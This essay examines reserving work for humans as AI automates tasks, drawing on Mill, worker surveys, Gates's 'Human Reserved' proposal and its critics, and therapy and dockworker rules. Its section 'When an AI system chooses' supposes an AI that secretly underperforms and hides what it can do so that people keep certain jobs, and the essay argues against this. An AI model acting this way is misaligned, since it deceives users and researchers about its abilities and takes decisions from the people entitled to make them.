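Endorsement on reflection is what someone would agree to if she knew the facts and thought them over. A host relies on it when he puts a blanket over a sleeping guest. It helps when nobody can ask the person, but it is someone else's guess about what she would want. If the guest wakes up and throws the blanket off, the host can't justify putting it back by saying she would want it.

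If the man who wants to use the software is allowed to, his colleagues may have to start using it too. The permission itself forces nothing on them, but if he finishes in an hour what takes them a week, the council may wonder why it is paying them.

### Mill on shorter hours

John Stuart Mill described this problem in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848). Suppose that cutting the factory day from ten hours to nine would be good for workers, because they would earn as much as before or nearly as much, and that they all know it. No worker can make the change alone, because if he leaves after nine hours while others stay for ten, his employer will replace him or dock a tenth of his wages.

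A promise among the workers wouldn't last either. If nearly everyone kept to nine hours, the pay for nine hours would rise to what ten had earned, and anyone who worked a tenth would get an extra hour's wages. The gain from breaking the promise would grow as more people kept it. Some would choose to work longer, others would then have to, and eventually everyone would work ten hours for no more than they had earned at the start.

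A law against the tenth hour would therefore carry out "the judgment of individuals respecting their own interest", not overrule it. Mill wasn't recommending such a law, and he regarded the effect on wages as a question of fact. He would have preferred nine hours to become the custom, with anyone free to work longer, but he doubted that the custom would survive.

### Two clinics and a machine

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a town has two clinics, each owned by its staff, who read their patients' scans themselves. A machine could read the scans as accurately, at the same cost, and have the results ready overnight. Each clinic earns 10 points a year from its patients, and its staff value reading the scans at another 3 points. If only one clinic automates, patients who want quick results move to it from the other, and 4 points of income move with them. If both automate, nobody moves.

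| | Clinic B keeps its staff on scans | Clinic B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A keeps its staff on scans | A gets 13, B gets 13 | A gets 9, B gets 14 |
| Clinic A automates | A gets 14, B gets 9 | A gets 10, B gets 10 |

A is one point better off if it automates, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both automate and end up with 10 points each, although both would have had 13 if neither had. In general, if the work is worth *w* to the staff and a clinic can take *t* from its rival by automating, then automating gains it *t* − *w* whatever the rival does, but each clinic loses *w* when both automate. This happens whenever *t* is larger than *w* and *w* is above zero. If the staff valued the work at 5 points, they would keep doing it without a law. Because they value it at 3, the clinics need a law to get the outcome they both prefer, and both would vote for it.

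*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that owners who care only about profit can fall into a similar trap. In the paper's model, laid-off workers spend less, which reduces sales for every firm in the industry. Suppose ten equal firms each pay workers $100 a day, AI would do the same work for $80, and each laid-off worker spends $35 a day less on what the industry sells. A firm that replaces one worker saves $20 a day and bears only a tenth of the lost sales, or $3.50. But if all ten firms replace their workers, each saves $20 per worker and loses $35 in sales. An agreement to hold back would collapse, because each firm earns more by automating, whatever the others do.

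Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing automation rather than reserving tasks for humans. The tax would equal the sales that a firm's automation costs its rivals, which in this example is $31.50 a day. A firm that could save $60 by automating would still do so, while one that could save only $20 would keep its worker. The trap is much smaller if people who lose their jobs soon find new work at similar pay, because few sales are then lost and the firms have little reason to want the tax.

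### When some clinics disagree

Now suppose that clinic B's staff find scans tedious, so that reading them lowers B's score by 3 points instead of raising it by 3. B gets 10 points if both clinics automate and 7 if a law requires people to read the scans, so the law overrules B's judgment while still carrying out A's.

Without a law, clinics A and B both automate. A does it reluctantly, because it can't afford to be the only clinic that doesn't, while B does it gladly. Observing their behavior wouldn't distinguish them, but asking each clinic whether it would rather have every clinic automate or none would.

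If a region has fifteen clinics and twelve of them vote for the law, Mill's argument applies to those twelve but not to the three that were outvoted. Outvoting them may be fair, as it can be with a tax, but the region can't claim that it is only helping them do what they wanted.

Mill preferred customs that people can depart from, which suggests exempting the three clinics. This works if they are small and take few patients from the rest. If they take enough to make a fourth clinic automate, and then a fifth, the exemption defeats the rule's purpose. A tax on automated scans would be a compromise, because clinics that strongly dislike the work could pay to avoid it.

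### When patients bear the cost

The payoff table leaves out patients, who change clinics to get their results the next morning. A law that keeps people reading the scans raises each clinic's payoff by 3 points but makes every patient wait for results.

Two petrol stations on the same road face the same kind of payoff table. Each would gain by undercutting the other, but both would rather keep prices high. A law fixing the high price would give both owners what they want at drivers' expense, which is why most countries forbid such agreements instead of enforcing them. A law that protects sellers from competition that hurts them all is therefore justified only if their customers are no worse off or agree to the loss.

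Mill's other example shows how easily an argument based on a group's consent can overlook people outside it. Edward Gibbon Wakefield wanted to put a high price on land in new colonies, so that settlers wouldn't scatter and labourers would work for wages for some years before buying farms. Mill defended the plan, as he had defended shorter hours, by arguing that each settler would gain from restraint only if the others showed it too. This argument considers only what the settlers would agree to, but colonists tried versions of the plan in South Australia and New Zealand, where other people already lived on the land.

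The clinics could ask their patients for consent. Many might accept a day's wait so that the staff can keep work they love, especially if anyone who is frightened or in a hurry can choose the machine instead. Patients would have much less reason to accept missed cancers, whatever the staff had agreed among themselves.

### What undermines consent

A person who is misled about why a task needs doing consents to less than she appears to. If a council falsely tells a resident that its software failed, her agreement to fill the gap doesn't cover taking a job that the council kept from a machine. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines deception as trying to plant a false belief in someone who has not agreed to it and would refuse if they knew what was going on.

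This definition allows some concealment. A chess player might ask a program to play at her level without telling her which of its blunders are deliberate. She has then agreed not to know. The retired engineer who gets a deliberately bad draft of her newsletter has not agreed to any concealment.

Having no other income also weakens consent. A resident who can't pay her rent will probably accept the captioning job, but she would probably accept Barry's job of moving rocks between boxes too. She may be wise to say yes, and the council doesn't wrong her by making the offer, but her acceptance is weak evidence that she values the work. It is even weaker evidence if the council cut her benefits the month before, because the council then created the pressure behind what it now treats as her choice. Mill's factory hand, under similar pressure, "chose" the ten-hour day because he would otherwise have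 lost a tenth of his wages or his job. A basic income would make it easier to refuse, so acceptance would be better evidence that a person values the work.

The hardest cases involve people who have come to want the only thing they could get. Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. An adaptive preference forms in the same way, when someone stops wanting a thing because she can't have it and doesn't notice that this is why. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want less. Critics of sheltered workshops suspect adaptive preferences in workers who say they are content but have never had another offer. A resident who has captioned photographs for ten years might likewise say she doesn't want to do anything else.

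But the same suspicion applies to people who prefer the machine. Someone who has never written a letter without AI may say he wouldn't enjoy it, but he may know no more about it than the fox knew about the grapes. A preference for work can be suspect too, since someone who has only known a world of jobs may be wrong to think she would hate life without one. Experience shapes nearly every preference in this way, so a reserver could use the idea to dismiss any answer they didn't like.

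A better response is to let people try the other option and then ask them again. The council could offer the captioner six months on full pay with no duties, and offer someone who has turned down the job six months of doing it. If both still prefer what they preferred before, it becomes much harder to say that they don't know what they want. However, six months may be too short to build a life without work while most of one's friends still have jobs.

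### What workers say they want

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025 about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Workers rated only tasks they knew from their own jobs. After considering whether they enjoyed the task and whether they feared for their job, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI system to do the task for them if it could do it completely.

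Workers' average rating of how much they wanted a task automated was above the midpoint for 46.1% of the tasks. Strong average preferences were unusual, with about 7% of tasks averaging 4 or more and about 6% averaging 2 or less. Workers wanted automation less for tasks they enjoyed, though the correlation was modest. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks scored above the midpoint.

People who were open to automating a task most often said it would free their time for more valuable work, with 69% of those responses giving this reason. This reason holds only if that work will still be there. A saleswoman who hands over her reports to spend more time with clients might answer differently if she expected AI to take over the client work next.

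Shao and colleagues also asked about partial help, using their Human Agency Scale. At H1 the AI system does the task alone, at H3 the person and the system are equal partners, and at H5 the system can't function without continuous human involvement. H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group that mostly chose H5. When 52 AI experts rated the same tasks, they thought 47.5% of the tasks needed less human involvement than the workers thought necessary.

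Shao and colleagues conclude that workers want more agency than the technology requires. But they asked workers how much collaboration a task would *need* to be done effectively, not how much they wanted. A proofreader who picked a high number may just have thought that AI makes mistakes. Of the workers who voiced worries about AI in interviews, 45% doubted its accuracy or reliability, while 23% feared that it would replace them. Doubts about accuracy may well have faded since early 2025, because the systems have improved so much. Workers' ratings of how much they want a task automated are better evidence about reserved tasks, because for those ratings workers were told to suppose that the AI could do the whole task.

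AI may be moving towards the tasks that people would rather keep. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 workers how 171 tasks felt to them, then had a language model imitate such workers and rate 10,131 tasks. They used patents to identify tasks that AI could plausibly do or greatly speed up, and compared these with tasks it was less likely to affect. The first group scored higher for creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work, and the second for emotional awareness, meeting in person and building relationships.

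The differences were often small, and Ranjit and colleagues counted any difference over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. When they used only the ratings from real people, the results for happiness and freedom held up, but the result for creativity did not. They also measured which tasks AI might affect, including tasks where it would only help people. The study gives some reason to worry that automation won't begin with drudgery, but it can't show that people are already losing the work they love.

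People are clearest about which tasks they want to give up. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) analysed 620 ratings, apparently from the same survey. It measured how pointless a task feels with a scale based on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", using items such as whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing the task. For each standard deviation a task rose on this scale, workers' wish to hand it to AI rose by 0.39 points out of five.

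How purposeful tasks felt varied a lot within a single job. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less so. If a hospital tried to protect nursing by reserving for nurses whatever AI does best, it might well leave them the record-keeping and automate the diagnosis. Ghia and colleagues add that a task can feel pointless and still matter, as records do when something goes wrong. That is a reason to make sure a person or a machine keeps the records, but it doesn't justify making the nurse do it for her own good.

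### From a preference to a rule

None of these surveys asked workers to agree to a rule. A translator who doesn't want AI to translate novels for her has stated a preference about her own work, without agreeing that her colleague should have to work by hand or that readers should pay more for the book. She may not even want the rule for herself if it would also stop her from using AI on a rush job.

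The inference also fails in the other direction. Clinic A would say it wants to automate, given what its rival is doing, but would still vote for a law against automation. A worker who rates automation 4 out of 5 may be thinking of her own deadlines in a firm where everyone else already uses AI.

To find out whether workers consent, researchers could ask them to rank four outcomes: everyone in their trade uses AI for the task, nobody does, only they do, or only the others do. Researchers could then explain what workers and their customers would lose under a rule against using AI for the task, and ask again. A law would enforce the preference of workers who still ranked "nobody" above "everyone". It would need a different justification for the other workers and for customers, whom these surveys didn't ask.

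The status quo doesn't respect workers' consent either. Ranjit and colleagues point out that managers, vendors and technical teams usually decide which tasks to give to AI before workers can take part, especially where workers have little bargaining power. They suggest formal consultation, collective bargaining over AI, and giving union representatives access to information about how the systems allocate work. These arrangements could show whether people at a clinic want to automate or feel they have to, though they wouldn't produce unanimous agreement.

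### When someone asks for a result

An AI system that talks with one person at a time can often ask her whether she wants to do a task herself. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid encouraging people to rely on it when this isn't in their interest, and considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. It gives the example of someone who asks for code and may not want to learn how to write it. This changes if the person has said that she wants to improve her skills.

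On this approach, the retired engineer who asks for a newsletter should get one, because she asked for a result and there is no reason to assume that she wants a lesson. If she mentioned last month that she would like to write better, the system might offer to comment on her draft instead. If she replies that the printer closes in an hour, the system should write the newsletter, because her reply is better evidence of what she wants now than a guess based on last month's remark.

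Claude may treat reliance differently when it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in the person's interest, an exception that a paternalist could exploit. In Anthropic's example, someone leans on Claude for emotional support. Claude can still give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to. A system that used the same inference to withhold the newsletter would be replacing her judgment with its own.

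Other passages limit the exception. Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, even risky ones. If it thinks a programmer has chosen a poor way to fix a bug, it can say so, but it should then try to fix it the programmer's way. It may decline all or part of a task without giving reasons, but it must make clear that it is declining and may not pass off deliberately poor work as its best. An employer who builds a product on Claude can restrict what it does, for instance so that trainees write their own reports. The trainees haven't agreed to that restriction, but Claude should still tell them what it can't help with there, so that they can look for help elsewhere.

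These are statements of intent. The online introduction to Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

Endorsement on reflection also requires facts the person may not have. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is a year-long study of 42 staff at a hospital system where AI had begun to draft radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. Planning became 15% faster, and staff felt more confident. After some months, one experienced specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly. The study relied on interviews, workshops and sessions in which clinicians talked through their work, so it is better evidence that they felt their judgment fading than of how much it had faded.

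If asked in the first month whether the reliance was acceptable, the specialist might well have said yes, but that answer would have left out the most important drawback. This doesn't justify taking the tool away for the specialist's own good, though the patients' safety might. The system does have a reason to report what the specialist can't easily see. It could point out that the last forty plans went through unchanged, and offer to let the specialist draft the next one alone. A specialist who declined would at least have known the relevant fact when deciding.

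## Which roles are kept, and who decides

A radiation specialist can choose to draft the next treatment plan without AI, but whether planning remains a human job depends on rules that bind her hospital and its competitors. Bill Gates has made the best-known proposal for such rules, though he has said much more about which roles people should keep than about who should choose them.

### Gates's "Human Reserved" jobs

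Gates (2026), in *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, argues that the world needs a plan to make AI's benefits outweigh its harms, and that part of the plan should be to keep some jobs for people even when machines could do them. He compares these jobs to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to because they would lose something they value more. The idea came partly from watching professional carers look after his father, who had Alzheimer's disease. They understood what his father needed even when he couldn't say it clearly, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026). The article contrasts the proposal with the usual case for keeping a "human in the loop", which is that machines make mistakes. That case weakens as machines improve, and Gates wants a reason that would still apply if machines did the work well.

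Gates gives a personal and an economic reason for reserving some roles for humans. The personal reason is that people should get some things only from another person. A robot could tell a patient that she has an incurable disease, he writes, "Yet it shouldn't." In his interview with Axios, he added childcare and jury service as examples. The economic reason is that a machine might displace many people who can't easily change jobs. His example is a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction and can't be expected to feel fulfilled by a job in an elder care facility.

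Gates told Axios that people might keep some jobs permanently and protect others only temporarily, to help workers such as factory staff near the end of their careers. A country could also phase AI into an occupation over years or decades. In teaching and health care, he would protect the profession and let its members use AI to do more. The National (2026) quotes him suggesting that some countries might insist on human carers for old people, while Japan, which is short of young workers, might welcome a robot.

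The personal ground mostly covers human-essential tasks, which people keep for the sake of the patient, the child or the defendant. Only the economic ground is a reason to keep work for the worker's sake. Gates extends it beyond strictly reserved tasks, because he expects the machine to be cheaper. In his example, a worker paid $20 an hour loses the job to a robot that costs $10 an hour. Over a year of 2,000 hours, the worker costs $40,000 and the robot $20,000. If the government took the whole saving and gave it to the worker, the total bill would still be $40,000, and the worker would have $20,000 and a free year. Whether the worker would be better off with the job depends on what else they could earn and how much they like the work. Gates accepts that keeping people employed would cost something, but he thinks AI will make society rich enough to "afford a little inefficiency".

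He also proposes taxing robots and AI tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies bill by. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off the cost of a robot immediately, so the tax system favours the robot. A tax would slightly slow replacement in every job and leave each decision to the employer, whereas Human Reserved would stop replacement in chosen jobs.

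Gates told Axios that, in a very extreme version, a country might keep 40% of jobs for people at first, and that he couldn't get his estimate any higher. GeekWire reports that he has discussed this with Anthropic's model Claude, looking at shorter workdays and earlier retirement as ways to spread the remaining work. Spreading work this way can make the share of jobs kept much larger than the share of work kept. If people kept a fifth of today's working hours and everyone in work halved their day, there would be 40% as many jobs as now.

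### Etzioni's reply

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, the first head of the Allen Institute for AI, replied in GeekWire that Human Reserved was Gates's best idea but also his most privileged. He accepts the personal argument for it but rejects the economic one. He argues that if a government keeps people in their jobs because they have nowhere else to go, it protects those jobs for a while and makes the service more expensive. A young family buying its first house would pay to protect the builder's job, even if the family was no better off than the builder.

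This is a strong objection to protecting an occupation, but a weaker one to protecting only its current workers. If a government let builders over 55 keep their jobs until they retired at 67, and let firms use robots for every new post, the extra cost would shrink each year and end after twelve years. It would also help the people who, on Scripter's argument, have built their lives around their work the most.

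It would not help the young, though. Etzioni cites research from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Their employment is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. He says the harm has come through jobs that employers never advertised, not through layoffs. A firm that has to keep its older staff may advertise even fewer jobs.

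Etzioni thinks the personal ground also has a problem where carers are scarce. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and government statisticians project about 765,000 openings a year through 2034. About a third of home care aides are immigrants, and tighter immigration enforcement threatens that supply. If the law allows only people to provide care, and too few people do, care will go to the families who can pay the most, just as Gates's father had carers around the clock because someone could pay them.

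The number of openings overstates the shortage, because it includes posts that one aide leaves and another soon fills. In the future that Gates fears, many displaced workers would also be looking for jobs. Etzioni himself argued nine years earlier that such workers should move into caregiving, though he thought raising pay enough to attract them would take a lot of money. But even a modest shortage is enough for his argument. Suppose old people in a town need 1,000 hours of care a week, and carers can supply 600. If the town bans machines, 400 hours go uncovered, mostly in poorer homes.

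Etzioni would use machines for those hours. He describes Jan Worrell, an 85-year-old who lives alone in Washington State with an AI companion called ElliQ, which engages her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink water and keep moving. He discloses that he sits on ElliQ's board. But allowing machines leaves open who gets the 600 hours with a person. Rich families could still buy most of them, leaving poor families with a machine all day. The town could instead guarantee everyone some hours with a human carer and allow machines for the rest. That would protect what Gates valued in his father's care without forbidding anything.

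Etzioni would also drop the token tax. A class that learns calculus with an AI tutor uses tokens continuously, while a system that replaces a 40-person call centre might use few, so the tax could fall hardest on the uses Gates wants to protect. He would rather tax labour and capital equally, and spend the proceeds on retraining workers and topping up the pay of those who end up in lower-paid jobs.

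### What the public would keep

Friis and Riley's survey found that Americans would accept far more automation if AI did the job better and more cheaply. Their 2025 working paper, *Performance or Principle*, examines why some people still objected, using a scale of moral repugnance that measures how far people think using AI for something is wrong whatever its benefits. They found that about 12% of occupations were off-limits by this measure.

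The Harvard Business School AI Institute says that these occupations tend to involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking or spiritual leadership. Its summary also describes "moral friction zones", where AI is capable but people reject it, in jobs such as school psychologist and fraud examiner. In "latent zones", which include cashiers and conveyor operators, people would accept AI, but it can't yet do the job.

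Many cashiers and conveyor operators would struggle to change careers, which is a reason to protect their jobs on Gates's economic ground. Yet the public seems ready to automate those jobs as soon as machines are good enough. The survey therefore supports the personal ground much more than the economic one. It also suggests that a government reserving 40% of jobs for people would have to protect many that voters don't regard as special.

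Evidence may not change strong feelings about AI. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reports that most people don't oppose using AI, but that most of those who do would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. Its results fit the idea that people start with an intuition and reason from there. The intuition may still be right. Someone who recoils from a robot at a deathbed may have noticed something she can't put into words, though the reasons she gives afterwards may not describe it accurately.

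Feelings of this kind also change. The economist Alvin Roth notes in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) that people once condemned lending money at interest, which is now routine, and once accepted indentured servitude, which now appals them. Friis and Riley's participants had to imagine an AI that outperformed a good therapist, since hardly any of them could have used one. A legislature would be unwise to turn their answers into a permanent list of roles kept for humans.

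If nine in ten people have a stable, well-informed preference for a human therapist, that is an excellent reason to make sure there are enough human therapists, but a much weaker reason to stop the tenth person from using a machine at night when no therapist is available. The survey doesn't show what participants would want during a shortage like the one Etzioni describes, because they compared AI with a human worker, not with having nobody at all.

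They were also mostly judging other people's jobs. When Shao and colleagues surveyed workers about their own tasks, the workers leaned towards automating nearly half of them. Those wishes don't seem to have much influence on how people use AI. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of Claude usage in data from December 2024 and January 2025, although some of those occupations may just be small.

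### Protecting recipients or protecting workers

A rule that keeps AI out of a job can protect the people who receive the service, the people who provide it, or both. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed in August 2025, lets only licensed professionals offer therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, but not to make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. They must review and approve any treatment plan it drafts. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. Gizmodo reports that Nevada passed a similar ban two months before Illinois.

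The Act's stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) quotes a further aim, "protecting the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers". As long as AI therapists are worse than human ones, the ban serves both aims. But if careful trials found an AI system at least as good as a licensed therapist, and patients didn't mind that it wasn't human, a state that only wanted to protect patients would look for a way to license it. The Act has no way to do that, because only an individual can hold a licence. Without any amendment, a law that began by protecting patients could then become one that mainly protects therapists.

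The two aims also call for different exceptions. A patient who understands the risks has a strong claim to opt out of a rule meant to protect patients. But if the rule is meant to protect therapists' jobs, the state can't let many patients opt out, or the jobs will be lost anyway. The Act defines consent in detail, but only for clients who agree to let AI process a recorded or transcribed session. A client's consent doesn't allow a company to offer her an AI therapist.

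Dockworkers on the east and Gulf coasts of the United States have a rule that clearly exists for workers' benefit. A six-year contract that their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, signed with employers in 2025 bars fully automated equipment, which works without any human involvement, but allows ports to add machines that people still operate. Hardly anyone cares whether a person moved their container, so shippers gain nothing from the ban and may face higher charges or slower ports.

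In 1960, the west coast dockworkers' union instead accepted new machines in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed members' earnings. Both agreements protected dockworkers, but the 1960 one gave up much of the dock work. Anyone who prefers the newer approach has to explain what the work gives dockworkers that the money would not.

Legislators can also regulate layoffs without restricting which tasks machines do. South Korean law already requires a firm to show an urgent business need and consult workers' representatives before it lays people off. In 2026, lawmakers there proposed bills on job cuts related to AI. A layoff rule can give workers time or money while the firm still uses the machine, so customers lose less than under a ban. But like protection for older builders, it does little for people the firm would otherwise have hired.

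### Comparing the people who could decide

Gates doesn't want AI companies to decide which roles to keep for humans. He writes that in a democracy "it's not their role to decide these things", and he calls for a public process that includes elected officials, teachers, health workers and community leaders. He adds that people still need to work out, in public, the criteria for these decisions and ways to stop companies from cheating.

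| Who decides | Knowledge | Self-interest | Accountability | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature | Broad, but often thin on particular tasks | Votes and donations | Elections and courts | Slow |
| A profession | Detailed knowledge of the work | Members' income and status | Mainly to members, with some state oversight | Slow, since members may benefit from the rule |
| A union and an employer | Detailed knowledge of the workplace | Opposed interests that partly check each other | To members and owners | Fairly easy when the contract ends |
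| An AI developer | Detailed knowledge of the system, less of users' lives | Sales and reputation | To customers, owners and regulators | Quick, if the company agrees |
| An AI system | Potentially detailed knowledge of each user | Hard to establish | Only through its developer | Quick, if anyone notices |

A legislature has the best claim to speak for everyone, since patients, taxpayers and displaced workers can all vote, but it tends to make blunt rules. Illinois forbids therapists to let AI detect a client's emotions or mental states. This seems to rule out software that alerts a therapist to signs of despair she has missed, even if she checks every alert. Laws can also stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. The Illinois Act has no expiry date, and the American law on subminimum wages has survived since 1938 partly because only Congress can end it.

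The people who do a job know best which parts of it need a person, but they also gain the most from saying that every part does. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told people who whitened teeth in shopping centres that they were practising dentistry illegally. Many of the dentists offered whitening themselves, usually at higher prices. The board may have been sincere about safety, but in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that a board controlled by active members of the trade is exempt from competition law only if the state actively supervises it. An AI system that threatened dentists' income would give such a board at least as strong a motive to act against it. But a profession can usually only ask companies outside its control for restraint, as leading mathematicians have asked AI developers.

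Unions and employers have opposing interests, so neither can dictate the contract. The dockworkers' contract ends in 2030, when both sides will have to negotiate the ban again. But shippers, lorry drivers and young people who might want a dock job have no part in the negotiations. An employer without a union can reserve tasks for staff more easily, but it can drop the policy just as easily when a competitor cuts its prices.

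Gans (2026) argues in *Replaceable but Employed* that developers may have a financial reason to automate meaningful work rather than reserve it for people. Suppose a restorer of old books accepts $30 an hour because she finds the work meaningful. Someone invents a machine that could replace her and costs $33 an hour to run. Knowing she could be replaced, she finds the job less meaningful and won't do it for under $36. The developer can now charge her employer $35 an hour and make a profit, even though the machine costs more to run than she used to charge. This is possible only because the invention made her work less meaningful to her. Gans concludes that inventions can be profitable even when they make society worse off, and that developers may therefore prefer to automate more meaningful, lower-paid tasks.

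He also finds that workers can lose meaning at firms that never adopt the machine. If so, a legislature that reserves the restorer's job for humans once the machine exists can keep her employed but can't fully restore what the job meant to her. That fits Cordasco and Véliz's account of workers who know that others are keeping them on as a favour. This doesn't mean a government should decide which machines people may invent, since a machine that makes someone's job less meaningful may also save lives.

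A legislature seems better suited to making rules that bind everyone, as long as it gives each rule an end date and states whom it protects. People in the trade could tell legislators what the work involves, but someone with no stake in the result should measure how well machines do it. Where a rule affects only one workplace, a contract is usually better because the people it covers know the work and can change the terms sooner.

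### Who gets the good roles

Even if the jobs reserved for humans are chosen fairly, they could still be distributed unfairly. The philosopher Paul Gomberg (2007) addresses this problem, though without reference to AI, in *How to Make Opportunity Equal*, a book about contributive justice, which concerns what people are able to contribute rather than what they receive. If a hospital has 30 jobs that develop complex skills and 70 that consist of routine work, 70 people will spend their working lives on routine work even if the competition for the other 30 jobs is perfectly fair. Gomberg would have everyone do some of the routine work so that everyone also has a chance to master something complex and be esteemed for it.

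The same arithmetic applies to Gates's 40%. Suppose a town of 100 adults, all of whom used to have jobs, keeps 40 full-time jobs for people, 10 in teaching and 30 in packing boxes. If 40 people take one each, the other 60 have no job, and most of the 40 pack boxes. If the town shares the hours equally instead, everyone works two days a week, including half a day of teaching.

But a machine could pack the boxes, so the town should ask why people are doing it. If they need the wage, the town could pay them an income and let the machine do the packing. If some of them like the work, the town could keep it for them and excuse everyone else. Gomberg's hospital has to share its drudgery because somebody must do it, but the town could leave its drudgery to machines. Giving dull work to the people with the least power to refuse would repeat one of the worst features of sheltered workshops.

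Sharing the good jobs is harder than sharing the bad ones, because complex work takes practice. Gomberg thinks far more people could master it than now get the chance. But someone who teaches for half a day a week will probably improve more slowly than someone who teaches every day, and their pupils will be taught less well as a result. Captioning photographs or repairing footpaths would be much easier to share. Jury service, one of Gates's examples, is already close to Gomberg's ideal, because courts choose jurors at random, jurors serve briefly, and nobody can make a career of it.

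Without a deliberate effort, the best reserved roles would probably go to people who are already doing well. Dentists and therapists have licensing boards and lobbyists, while cashiers mostly don't. Public sympathy might not correct this. Friis and Riley found that the occupations in which people resist AI tend to pay more and to employ disproportionately white and female workers. Protecting those occupations could therefore widen pay and racial gaps, even if it helped women relative to men. Home care is an exception, since many people want to keep it human but few want to pay much for it. Reserving it would make aides' jobs secure, but security alone wouldn't make a job that pays $34,900 a year a good one.

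### When an AI system chooses

Suppose an AI system used by most of a country starts leaving certain tasks to people without telling anyone. The tasks suit the people who get them, nobody receives worse service, and a wise legislature would have chosen much the same tasks. It is natural to feel uneasy about this, but harder to say what is wrong.

One problem is that the system controls the evidence about its own choice. People can know that a task is reserved only if they know a machine could do it. If the council pretends that its captioning software has failed, a resident can discover this by trying similar software on her laptop, but if the software itself pretends, she will get the same false result there. Researchers testing the system would record that AI can't do the task, and students would choose careers based on that result. Even whether anyone receives worse service would be hard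 to check, because the comparison depends on how well the system performs when it is trying.

The system's reach makes this worse. A dental board can exclude competitors in one state, and people can compare its rules with those of neighboring states. Copies of a single AI model can make the same choice in every office in the country at once, which has the effect of a law without any legislature having voted on it. If rival models have learned from similar data, they may well make the same choice, and then switching products won't help.

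The deepest objection applies even if the system announces everything it does. In *Republicanism*, Philip Pettit (1997) argues that a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in her life, even if they never use it badly. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. People whose useful work depended on an AI system continuing to hold back would be in a similar position. They might have good jobs but no way to overrule the system that left those jobs to them. If a law reserved jobs for people instead, they could campaign against it if it was badly chosen.

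Most people have very little power over the rules they live under now. One vote rarely changes anything, and a dental board that protects its members' fees may treat the public worse than a benevolent machine would. If the system's choices really are better, people would be worse off for insisting on making their own, and in an emergency the harm might be too great to accept. But deciding which jobs to keep for people is seldom an emergency, and people could still use the system's knowledge. It could report honestly what it can do, recommend which tasks to leave to people, and then do whatever they decide. People would lose the benefit of its judgment only where they rejected its advice.

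Advice can also be very influential. Gates has discussed with Claude how a country might keep 40% of jobs for people, and he remains free to ignore its advice. But if legislators, unions and licensing boards all consulted the same few models, the models' assumptions about which work is good for people could end up in every rule. Officials could make this easier to spot by publishing their questions and the answers they received, and by hearing from workers and the people they serve before consulting a model.

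## Mathematics as a test case

Mathematicians who want AI developers to hold back have had to ask, because no licensing board can forbid a company to prove theorems. They made several requests between June and October 2026, not all for the same thing. Mathematics is a hard case because once an AI has proved a theorem, nobody else can be the first to prove it. A city that regrets automating its buses, by contrast, can put its drivers back to work.

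### What AI has proved

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for flowing fluids can break down. Mathematicians consider it one of the hardest open questions in their subject. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician involved in the episode, who called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". Within two weeks, the same internal model had resolved more than a hundred other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI had begun training the model only on 28 August, and the pace surprised the company's own mathematicians.

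In November, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

Whether AI has done the mathematicians' task "at least as well" depends on what the task was. The correct proof they now have is enough if that was all they wanted, but it may be only a first step if they wanted people to understand *why* the primes behave as they do.

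### Lederman on being first

The philosopher Harvey Lederman worried about this in *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, before any of these proofs existed. He grew up thinking of discoveries as the grand prizes of life, and he compares today's mathematicians with the last polar explorers. Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole a month after Roald Amundsen and was devastated to find his rival's flag there. "A territory, once seen, can't be seen first again," Lederman writes. If machines make all the remaining discoveries, nobody will be able to live a life of discovery, and if discovery is valuable in its own right, that loss may be irreparable.

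Lederman finds this argument appealing but rejects it. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had gone worse, because he still spared people an enormous amount of suffering. Lederman concludes that the value of a discovery lies in what it brings about, such as the discoverer's joy, the understanding itself, or the solution to a practical problem.

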